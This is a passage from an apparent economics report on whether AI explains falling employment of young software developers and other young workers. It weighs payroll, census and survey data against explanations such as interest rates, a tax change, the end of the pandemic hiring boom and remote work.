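Another explanation is that new graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which language models also learn from text and code, so AI competes with them at what they do best. Experienced developers also have tacit knowledge, and AI can save them time on routine work without replacing that knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the easily checked, procedural tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while helping experienced staff accomplish more.

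If the hypothesis holds beyond software, young workers should lose ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers should do well in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The hypothesis also explains why two people who spend equal time coding might fare differently, which the coding-share example can't.

The hypothesis's main weakness is its assumption that AI can't acquire tacit knowledge. Programmers had to spell out every step for earlier software, but Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that modern AI learns from examples and can pick up rules that nobody has put into words. If they are right, experienced developers' advantage is less secure than the hypothesis implies. Some of that advantage comes from facts that no public text contains, such as why a company changed its payment system in 2019, but an agent with access to the company's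 messages and old code could learn many of those too. The hypothesis explains who feels the effects of AI first more convincingly than it predicts who will remain safe.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models who gains and loses from automation. In the model, every job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. People with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

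If a machine takes over an occupation's easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment falls. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall. Two clerical occupations in the United States illustrate the difference. Software took over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping and left them with the harder problems. For inventory clerks, it took over calculations and record-keeping and left them with counting and stocking.

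| Occupation | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Separately, they found that occupations shrank when they lost tasks and grew when they gained them. Automating an expert task can therefore both raise employment, because more people qualify for the job, and lower it, because less work remains. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge that weaker demand is another plausible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks.

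The same task can require expertise in one job and be routine in another. Routine code and debugging are the easy part of a senior engineer's job, so using AI for them should make the senior more specialised and better paid. For a junior, writing working code is the part that requires expertise. Autor and Thompson therefore predict lower pay for entry-level developers but possibly more jobs, as people enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

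So far the payroll data point the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment among young workers has come through employment rather than base pay. Pay may simply be slow to change or, more seriously, Autor and Thompson may have misjudged which tasks remain. If AI writes the code and people only have to describe what a customer needs, more people can do the job. But if they must check the code for subtle faults and decide how it should fit into a large system, fewer beginners can do it than before, and junior developers are closer to the accounting clerks. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of AI changes that had passed their tests, which suggests that much of the remaining work in professional software is of the harder kind.

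Early evidence from other jobs gives the theory some support. In socialscience.international's *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink reports that pay has risen in jobs where AI can do the low-expertise tasks, relative to jobs where it can do the same number of high-expertise tasks. This supports the theory's prediction about wages, but it is little evidence of how many beginners firms will hire.

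### The case for more jobs

*AI as Normal Technology* gives the strongest reasons to expect demand for developers to grow. It divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something people can rely on. AI has greatly sped up the building, but someone still has to understand the customer, choose between conflicting aims, and take responsibility for the result. If the first and last stages continue to need people, every additional piece of software brings work for developers. Most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry, and cheaper development could let many more businesses, such as dental or accounting practices, commission their own software.

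Those businesses might instead build the programs themselves. AI as Normal Technology argues that most probably won't, because languages such as COBOL and SQL raised similar hopes and did not replace professional programmers. But those languages still required users to write code, and today's agents do not, which weakens the comparison. The need for skilled judgment is still a good reason to doubt that many businesses will build their own software when it has to be secure and work for years.

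Technology also creates unforeseen kinds of work. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940, and that US statistical agencies did not recognise "data scientist" as a job before 2018 or "forward deployed engineer" before 2025. They warn that new work often goes to people other than those whose skills have lost value, and that it may come too slowly to offset the losses. That may be less of a problem for students, who have not yet specialised, than for a 50-year-old programmer.

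Juniors might also use AI to take on harder work sooner. Autor and Thompson cite a study of customer service in which AI helped new staff master the job faster. In Raymond and Dillon's equation, this would raise m for juniors, reversing the shift of tasks towards seniors. A junior who could safely add a feature to an old system in the first month would be worth hiring even if AI did all the traditional beginners' tasks. But the advantage may not last. Autor and Thompson note that in chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone, until the computers improved enough to play as well without human help.

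### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations predict fewer junior jobs, so a count of junior jobs can't distinguish them. They differ in what should happen to pay, to seniors and to the content of the work:

| Main effect of AI | Junior jobs | Junior pay | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for software grows too little | Fall | Flat or falling | Senior jobs fall too, but less |
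| Seniors take over juniors' tasks | Fall | Flat or falling | Seniors write more of the routine code |
| AI replaces codified knowledge | Fall | Flat or falling | Young workers lose ground in similar jobs outside software |
| AI removes the expert part of junior work | Rise | Falling | Firms hire people with less technical training |
| AI lets juniors do harder tasks | Hold steady or rise | Rising | Juniors get complex assignments earlier |

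Raymond and Dillon can count the workers in each group at a firm, but they can't observe the total volume of work, how the firm divides it or how fast each group completes it. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes the effect of scale, which is common to both. A gap between them must come from productivity or from tasks moving between the groups, but the comparison can't show which. Records of code changes, linked to the seniority of the person who submitted each one, would help separate these two causes.

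Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge whether AI could substantially speed up each one. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertisements' average AI exposure fell. Employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. The rest came from the combination of the two. For senior posts, shifts in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 71% of the decline, while for junior posts changes to the tasks played a larger part. Employers are thus changing what they ask beginners to do as well as how many they want, although an advertisement is a poor record of what a new employee ends up doing, and the timing alone doesn't prove that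 AI caused the changes.

To estimate the elasticity, economists would need cases in which the price of software fell for some customers but not others, for reasons unrelated to their demand. They would also need a good measure of software use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) recommends tracking continued use and maintenance instead of counting new projects, since AI makes it easy to start a program that nobody uses a month later.

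## What payroll and government records show about young workers

The best-known estimate of how young workers have fared uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first analysed these records in August 2025 and published a thorough revision a year later. Their results can be checked against government records and surveys, which cover the country more evenly but describe each worker's job less precisely. All these sources show weaker employment among young people in AI-exposed work, but how much weaker varies by source.

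### The ADP sample

ADP sorts workers into more than 7,000 standard job titles, which its research staff match to official occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare six age groups across the exposure quintiles. They follow only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company switching to ADP doesn't look like a burst of hiring. This balanced panel covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. A smaller panel goes back to January 2018 and is more useful for checking earlier trends.

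Each quintile has the same number of occupations, but not the same number of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a closely related sample of 25,000 firms, in which the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of all workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%. The most exposed quintile includes accountants, customer service representatives, receptionists and software developers, while the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and dishwashers.

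### How the 19% shortfall arises

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed quintiles had about 57% of the age group's jobs at the start. For every 1,000 young workers in the panel, the figures work out like this:

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | With 10% growth everywhere |
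|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three quintiles | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The exposed occupations have 507 young workers, but with equal growth they would have 627. The kept-pace shortfall is therefore 120 workers, or 19%. Total employment in the age group fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

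The 19% counts young people twice if they took less exposed jobs because they could not get exposed ones. If the total would have been 980 anyway, and both groups had shrunk by the same 2%, the exposed occupations would have had 559 young workers and the shortfall would be 9%. If many young people had moved into less exposed work, employment there should have grown unusually fast among the young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the three less exposed quintiles grew by between 5% and 16% in every age group, with no clear ordering by age, which is some evidence against such a shift.

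Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%, as fast as young workers' employment in less exposed jobs. A regression comparing the most exposed quintile directly with the least exposed one gives the same contrast. In the table, a gap of −17.9 means employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations. The last two columns concern how people use AI in each occupation.

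| Age | Most exposed minus least exposed, points (95% margin) | Effect of more automated use, points | Effect of more complementary use, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (±7.1) | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (±6.5) | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (±5.9) | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (±6.1) | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (±6.3) | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (±5.7) | −0.6 | +1.5 |

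Only the youngest group has a gap clearly different from zero. These figures are correlations, and that group's gap roughly halves when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

ADP Research reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. According to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, it was 3% lower in July, and it has fallen year on year for 34 months in a row, since the end of 2023. Young people's employment in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months, so the gap is now widening because exposed jobs are shrinking, rather than because other jobs are growing, as before.

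Employment has also begun to weaken among slightly older workers. In July, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was down 2.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed. Part of this weakness may reflect the same shortage of first jobs, since a graduate who wasn't hired at 23 in early 2023 was about 26 by mid-2026.

### Why earlier versions reported 13% and 16%

The first version of the study, with data to July 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and a later version, with data to September 2025, reported 16%. Both figures came from regressions that compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. If a bank cut hiring across all its departments, the regressions removed that general cut and counted only the additional fall in its exposed jobs.

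Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the kept-pace shortfall, which requires no such modelling. By this measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, a rise of four percentage points. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% overstates the growth because the two figures come from different measures.

The within-firm results have also become weaker. The team improved the way it matches ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in some missing occupations. When it applied the August 2025 version's firm-selection rules to the new data, the estimated decline in the most exposed quintile was about 5%, less than half the original, and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up, at about 12%. With looser rules, which admit many more small firms, the declines are about 7% and 11%, both statistically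 significant.

Within firms, the decline was larger in the second quintile of AI exposure, which includes many managers, financial analysts and graphic designers, than in the most exposed jobs. This is hard to explain by AI exposure alone. The within-firm method may also remove part of AI's effect, because it compares departments and would miss a firm using AI to hire fewer people in all of them. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

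### A large change in a small group

Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022, so even a steep fall in their employment hardly affects the total. Across all ages, employment in the ADP panel grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the quintile most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

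Atkinson and Yamco (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reached a similar conclusion in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, using public data from the Current Population Survey. They divided occupations into thirds by the same exposure scores and averaged the results over twelve months to reduce noise. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share employed in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment in the other groups rose or held roughly steady.

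That fall of 0.9 percentage points is about a twentieth of the starting share. It is much smaller than the ADP shortfall, although the two studies differ in age range, occupational grouping and end date. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if every missing job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

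However, a later Dallas Fed article reports that employment fell by 1% after late 2022 in the 10% of sectors most exposed to AI, using a different index of exposure. This is consistent with the growth in exposed occupations, because accountants and programmers also work in hospitals, factories and shops.

### Software developers and other exposed workers

The appendix to the ADP study charts software developers' employment by age group, starting in November 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the chart every month. In the October 2026 update, employment since ChatGPT's release had declined substantially among developers aged 22 to 25, declined modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers.

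This is the most direct evidence in the payroll records about junior software work, and it fits two explanations, that AI replaces beginners' tasks or that employers stopped recruiting beginners for other reasons. The number of customer service representatives similarly fell among workers up to 30 and grew among older ones. Age made little difference among stock clerks, whose work has low exposure to AI. Among home health aides, the youngest group grew fastest, the reverse of the software pattern.

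The 19% figure covers many occupations besides software. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed quintiles without any computer occupations, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 fell only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points in the panel that starts in 2021. When they left out technology firms instead, it was 16.6 points. A collapse in technology hiring therefore can't explain the overall result. The 19% figure also doesn't measure the shortfall in junior developers, so headlines that apply it to programmers are wrong.

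Total employment of developers is also uncertain. ADP Research found that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, while Bessen found that their employment grew over the long term to a record in 2026. These findings are hard to reconcile, but ADP's customers may have changed differently from the national workforce.

Household surveys include too few young software developers to track their employment reliably from month to month. The Current Population Survey reaches about 60,000 households a month, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in the sample each month. The estimated number of young developers often changes by 20% or more from one month to the next. A drop from 40 respondents to 32 would be a 20% fall, and a difference of eight people could easily be due to chance.

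Women are more exposed than men in these data, although men are more likely to work in software. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 43.8% of young women worked in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32.4% of young men. Since November 2022, employment in that quintile has fallen by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. The lab attributes the AI-related differences mainly to women and men doing different jobs. Employment growth was also lower for young women than for young men in every quintile, including the least exposed.

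### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ them the month before, and a separation when a worker no longer appears at a firm. They add up hires and separations separately over twelve months and divide each total by the number of workers a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 in all age groups. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce. The gap came from hiring. The team also checked whether more young workers were turning 26 or moving into less exposed occupations, and found no meaningful change in either.

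A general hiring slowdown could cause part of this gap even without AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. When firms stop recruiting, a 23-year-old graduate is still looking for a first job, while a 23-year-old warehouse worker may have started at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at jobs that mostly do not require a degree and, separately, at workers aged 18 to 21. They found a similar divergence in both, though the second group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

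*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau study, supports the finding with records from a much wider range of employers. It uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which link employers to their workers. These indicators record industry but not occupation, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by the industry's exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries was stable.

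The fall came mainly from fewer hires and appeared in most sectors of the economy. By early 2025, the hiring rate had largely recovered, but it was measured against a smaller workforce, so the same rate meant fewer hires. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 300 a year, a rate of 30%. If its young workforce shrinks by 12%, to 880, it can return to a rate of 30% by hiring 264, which is 36 fewer young people each year.

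A 12% fall is substantial for a comparison of whole industries, which should dilute any effect that AI has on particular occupations. An insurance company, for example, employs cleaners and security guards as well as claims clerks. Tucker also cannot isolate software developers, because someone who writes code for a hospital counts as a hospital worker and a receptionist at a software company as a software industry worker.

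The timing is harder to explain with AI. Tucker found an immediate drop in hiring after ChatGPT's release, but few firms could have replaced juniors with AI in the first months of 2023. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, but it seems more likely that something else started the decline. Tucker finds signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic and attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy. The ADP results are consistent with a later start for AI's effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably drove the earlier part.

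The Dallas Fed analysis shows at what point young people are failing to get into jobs. The Current Population Survey interviews the same people over several months, so Atkinson and Yamco could track their moves between jobs, unemployment and time outside the labour force. Young people in jobs highly exposed to AI had not become more likely to move from work into unemployment. Unemployed young people from highly exposed occupations found jobs at rates similar to those of other unemployed groups.

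The change was among people who had just entered the labour force, such as students finishing a degree. Atkinson and Yamco measured the share of them who went straight into a job instead of starting out unemployed. For young people entering the most exposed occupations, this share fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in November 2023. It held steady only for occupations with low exposure. The survey groups are small, even when averaged over a year, but the result is consistent with two much larger data sets, which also indicate that fewer first hires are the main cause of the change.

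The one sign of layoffs comes from a study of California unemployment-insurance claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees. California has an unusually large technology industry, so the finding may not hold for the rest of the country.

### Automation, experience and pay

If AI is reducing hiring, the effect on young workers should be largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Economic Index. They entered automated use, complementary use and the total amount of use into one regression, so each estimate holds the other two constant.

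The last two columns of the table by age show the difference in employment growth associated with an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, in each kind of use. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use. This gap shrinks steadily with age, to less than one point for workers over 40. More complementary use had no clear association with employment growth for the youngest workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for those over 40.

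Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence about how AI affects jobs, because interest rates and remote work give no obvious reason to expect it. The result also holds with different data. Using records of AI use from September 2025 to April 2026, the figure for the youngest group is 8.4 points. But all these records date from after the decline began. Firms that had already stopped hiring juniors, for whatever reason, may have given the leftover tasks to AI, which would produce the same correlation.

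The decline is also larger where AI use is heavier. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. It fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. But much of the technology industry, which cut back after the pandemic, is in the West, so these differences are weak evidence about AI.

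To test the idea that AI replaces codified (textbook) knowledge, the team had a language model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for codified and for tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers remains after an adjustment for education, so the result for young workers may reflect either AI replacing codified knowledge or something else that hurt occupations with many graduates. The researchers' instructions to the model also listed programming as codified knowledge, so software jobs were almost certain to score high on that measure.

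Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by exposure in any age group. Because a firm's average pay rises when it stops hiring low-paid beginners, the team looked separately at new recruits and at people who stayed with the same employer. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too.

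Software is a partial exception, because pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed. Fewer jobs and faster-rising pay fit Autor and Thompson's model of what happens when technology takes over an occupation's easier tasks, but the pay figures might mean only that firms cut their lowest-paid junior posts first. The figures also cover only base pay and leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal at technology companies. Tucker, whose study covers whole industries, found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in those most exposed to AI.

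### How far the ADP figures apply to the whole country

ADP has no job title for roughly 30% of workers in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford fill in the worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one, and drop workers who have neither. They report that the pattern stays the same without filled-in titles. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile does still fall, but by 8% instead of the 12% in the main version.

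The panel also contains very few firms with fewer than ten employees, and too many manufacturers and wholesalers. By design, it leaves out companies founded after January 2021 and those that closed before June 2026. Perhaps partly because of this, total employment in the panel grew by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% in official figures. If graduates who would once have joined a large firm now join a start-up, the panel shows a job loss even though those graduates are employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few small new firms among its customers in any case.

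The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, gives a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in ADP's records and by 2.2 points in the survey, with a 95% interval that runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP panel, makes almost no difference. The two sources disagree far more in some industries than in others:

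| Sector | ADP gap, points | Survey gap, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Manufacturing and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) |

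In professional services, information and finance, which include software companies, the two sources nearly match. In education, health and public administration, they have opposite signs. ADP's panel has relatively few young workers in schools, hospitals and government, but that explains little of the overall difference. Weighting the ADP gaps in the table by each sector's share of young workers nationally lowers the total only from 13 points to about 11. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the two sources showing different changes within the same sectors.

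Some of the difference between the survey's results and ADP's may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration in 2024, which altered the weight each respondent carries, and it advises against comparing totals across years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the survey's gap doubled to 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's. They conclude that the direction of the divergence agrees with national data but its size may be specific to their ADP sample.

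The close match in professional and information services is reassuring for software, but it covers all exposed jobs in those industries, from accountants to receptionists. The survey also ends in 2024, before coding agents spread, and the comparable ADP gap had grown to 20.5 points by mid-2026. The Stanford lab publishes monthly results by occupation, but nobody outside the project can examine the raw records because ADP, which helps fund the lab, does not allow their release. A firmer estimate would need frequently updated records of every American job that include the worker's age and occupation. Tucker's records come closest in coverage, but they don't include occupations, so they can't be used to count junior developers.

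## Other explanations, and studies that find little effect

Jobs with high AI exposure are mostly office jobs that require a degree and that people can do from home. So when a study compares these jobs with less exposed ones, anything else that hurt young office workers after 2021 will look like an effect of AI. Economists have proposed several such causes: the end of the pandemic hiring boom, higher interest rates, a US tax change, remote work, disrupted schooling and a general slump in hiring. Most began before ChatGPT existed.

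### When the decline began

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, analysed 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements for the most AI-exposed quintile of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment follows advertisements with a delay, because a firm that stops recruiting shrinks only as its staff leave. Iscenko and Curto Millet therefore attribute the fall in young workers' employment after November 2022 to a hiring freeze that began more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

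They also doubt that firms could have replaced juniors so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers in the earlier version of the ADP study had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

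Unemployment records give a similar starting date. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate workers' risk of being on unemployment benefit in each of 22 broad occupational groups. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed groups than in unexposed ones. That advantage began to shrink early in 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in the most exposed groups levelled off, whereas the spread of the technology should have pushed it steadily higher. A few states are exceptions, including California and Washington, where the risk for computing workers rose after the release. These exceptions deserve some weight for software because both states have large technology industries.

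Graduates who have never worked may not be able to claim this benefit, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of new starts in the most exposed tenth of jobs with its share of all new starts. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the gap appeared before November 2022. Recent classes also got fewer well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market had weakened for graduates in general.

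Employers might have cut recruitment because they expected AI to do the work later. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that counts against this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of how much office work AI could automate raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

The early start shows that AI did not begin the decline, but AI could have prolonged it by giving employers a new reason not to hire. Frank and colleagues say their design identifies timing, not causes. Their unemployment data also cover workers of all ages, while the largest changes in the payroll records are among people under 26.

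### The end of the pandemic boom

Some of the decline was a return to normal after the pandemic. Young workers' relative employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen 30 points since 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level. The reversal was complete, or nearly complete, when ChatGPT appeared.

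The peak came in mid-2020, a year before technology companies' hiring boom. Hiring collapsed across the economy that spring, but it fell less in exposed jobs, and departures from those jobs fell more. Much of the 13-point rise therefore probably reflects restaurants and shops closing while office staff worked from home. If so, its reversal had little to do with AI or with overhiring at technology companies.

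Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction for overhiring would have stopped at the old level of employment. That is not certain, because a firm that hired too many beginners can go without new ones for years. Suppose a firm needs 100 developers, of whom 20 are normally aged 22 to 25. In 2021 it hires ten more beginners than it needs, and few people resign afterwards. By 2025 those ten are over 25 but still fill ten posts, so the firm needs only ten young developers instead of 20, even if AI has had no effect.

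This overshoot should fade as the surplus staff leave. In the ADP records the gap was still widening in 2026, and employment of workers aged 26 to 30 in exposed jobs had started to fall too, although the surplus should be in that age group. The gap also hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. For software, though, the boom remains a strong explanation of the first year or so. Frank and colleagues note that job advertisements for developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell steeply.

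### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of distant profits, so firms postpone projects and the related hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, just as advertisements for exposed jobs were peaking. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile were in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

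They add that advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than those for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. In ADP's records, however, hiring fell less in exposed jobs during the pandemic, so advertisements may exaggerate how sensitive these jobs are to a downturn.

Frank and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adding the Fed's policy rate to their model of unemployment risk. Without it, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. Once they let the rate affect exposed occupations differently from others, that effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the remaining variation. But the Fed raised rates from near zero to over 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, just as AI tools were spreading. With only one such episode in the data, a regression has little information with which to separate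 their effects.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied with estimates by the economists Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The most AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive to interest rates than average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers' employment in the most AI-exposed occupations fell whether those occupations respond strongly or weakly to interest rates.

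Both sides rely on the same research. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Zens and colleagues for the finding that monetary policy has a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But that study dates from 2020, and the tasks that were easy to automate then are not necessarily those a language model can do. Its estimates also cover workers of all ages, group occupations coarsely and come from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods. They may therefore understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected software companies.

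Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* estimates how each industry responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and finds that highly exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to them. Tucker still attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline by mid-2025 to such changes. A quarter of the 12% fall in the most exposed industries and states would be three percentage points. Tucker found no evidence that interest rates could explain the sudden drop in hiring.

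Interest rates explain the 2022 downturn in job advertisements well, but they explain what followed poorly. The gap in the ADP data kept widening for at least 21 months after the Fed began cutting rates in September 2024.

### The tax change on software development

Through 2021, US companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the tax code required them to spread the deduction for domestic development, including developers' salaries, over five years.

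Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it had to spread the deduction over five years, starting from the middle of the first year, so it could deduct only a tenth of the spending in that year. That left a taxable profit of $900,000 and, at the federal rate of 21%, a tax bill of $189,000. It could deduct the rest later, but a young company may not have the cash to pay the tax in the meantime.

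The timing fits, and the rule's cost fell directly on software jobs. Frank and colleagues nevertheless call this explanation a hypothesis, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment. The rule also applied to senior developers' pay, so it doesn't explain why beginners suffered most, unless not recruiting was the easiest way for firms to save money.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the tax change an unlikely cause of their overall result, because the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Because this check leaves out junior developers, it can't measure how much the change affected them. Congress created a better test in July 2025 by restoring the immediate deduction for domestic research. If the tax change was a main cause, junior software hiring should then have started to recover. A year later, ADP's records showed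 no recovery in young people's employment in exposed jobs as a whole.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, make the most developed case for another cause. A beginner is partly an investment, because the firm accepts low output and spends senior staff's time on training in the hope of gaining an experienced worker. Remote work makes that investment less attractive by making supervision harder and learning slower. In their model, the value to a firm of hiring one more junior is

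V = (y − w + λS) / (r + λ + d)

where y is what the junior adds to yearly output after subtracting the senior time they take up, w is the junior's pay, λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, S is the value to the firm of having a senior, r is the discount rate, and d is the rate at which juniors leave.

For example, suppose a junior adds $60,000 a year and earns $70,000. If S is $100,000, λ is 0.25, d is 0.20 and r is 0.05, then V is (60,000 − 70,000 + 25,000) / 0.50, or $30,000. If remote supervision takes up another $5,000 of senior time and slower learning cuts λ to 0.20, V falls to about $11,000, and a firm with recruitment costs of $20,000 stops hiring juniors. In this model, AI could have the same effect by reducing what a junior adds to output, so a fall in junior hiring is not enough on its own to identify the cause.

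There is good evidence that working away from teammates slows learning. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their teammates, and younger engineers benefited most. In another study, the same team estimated that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019.

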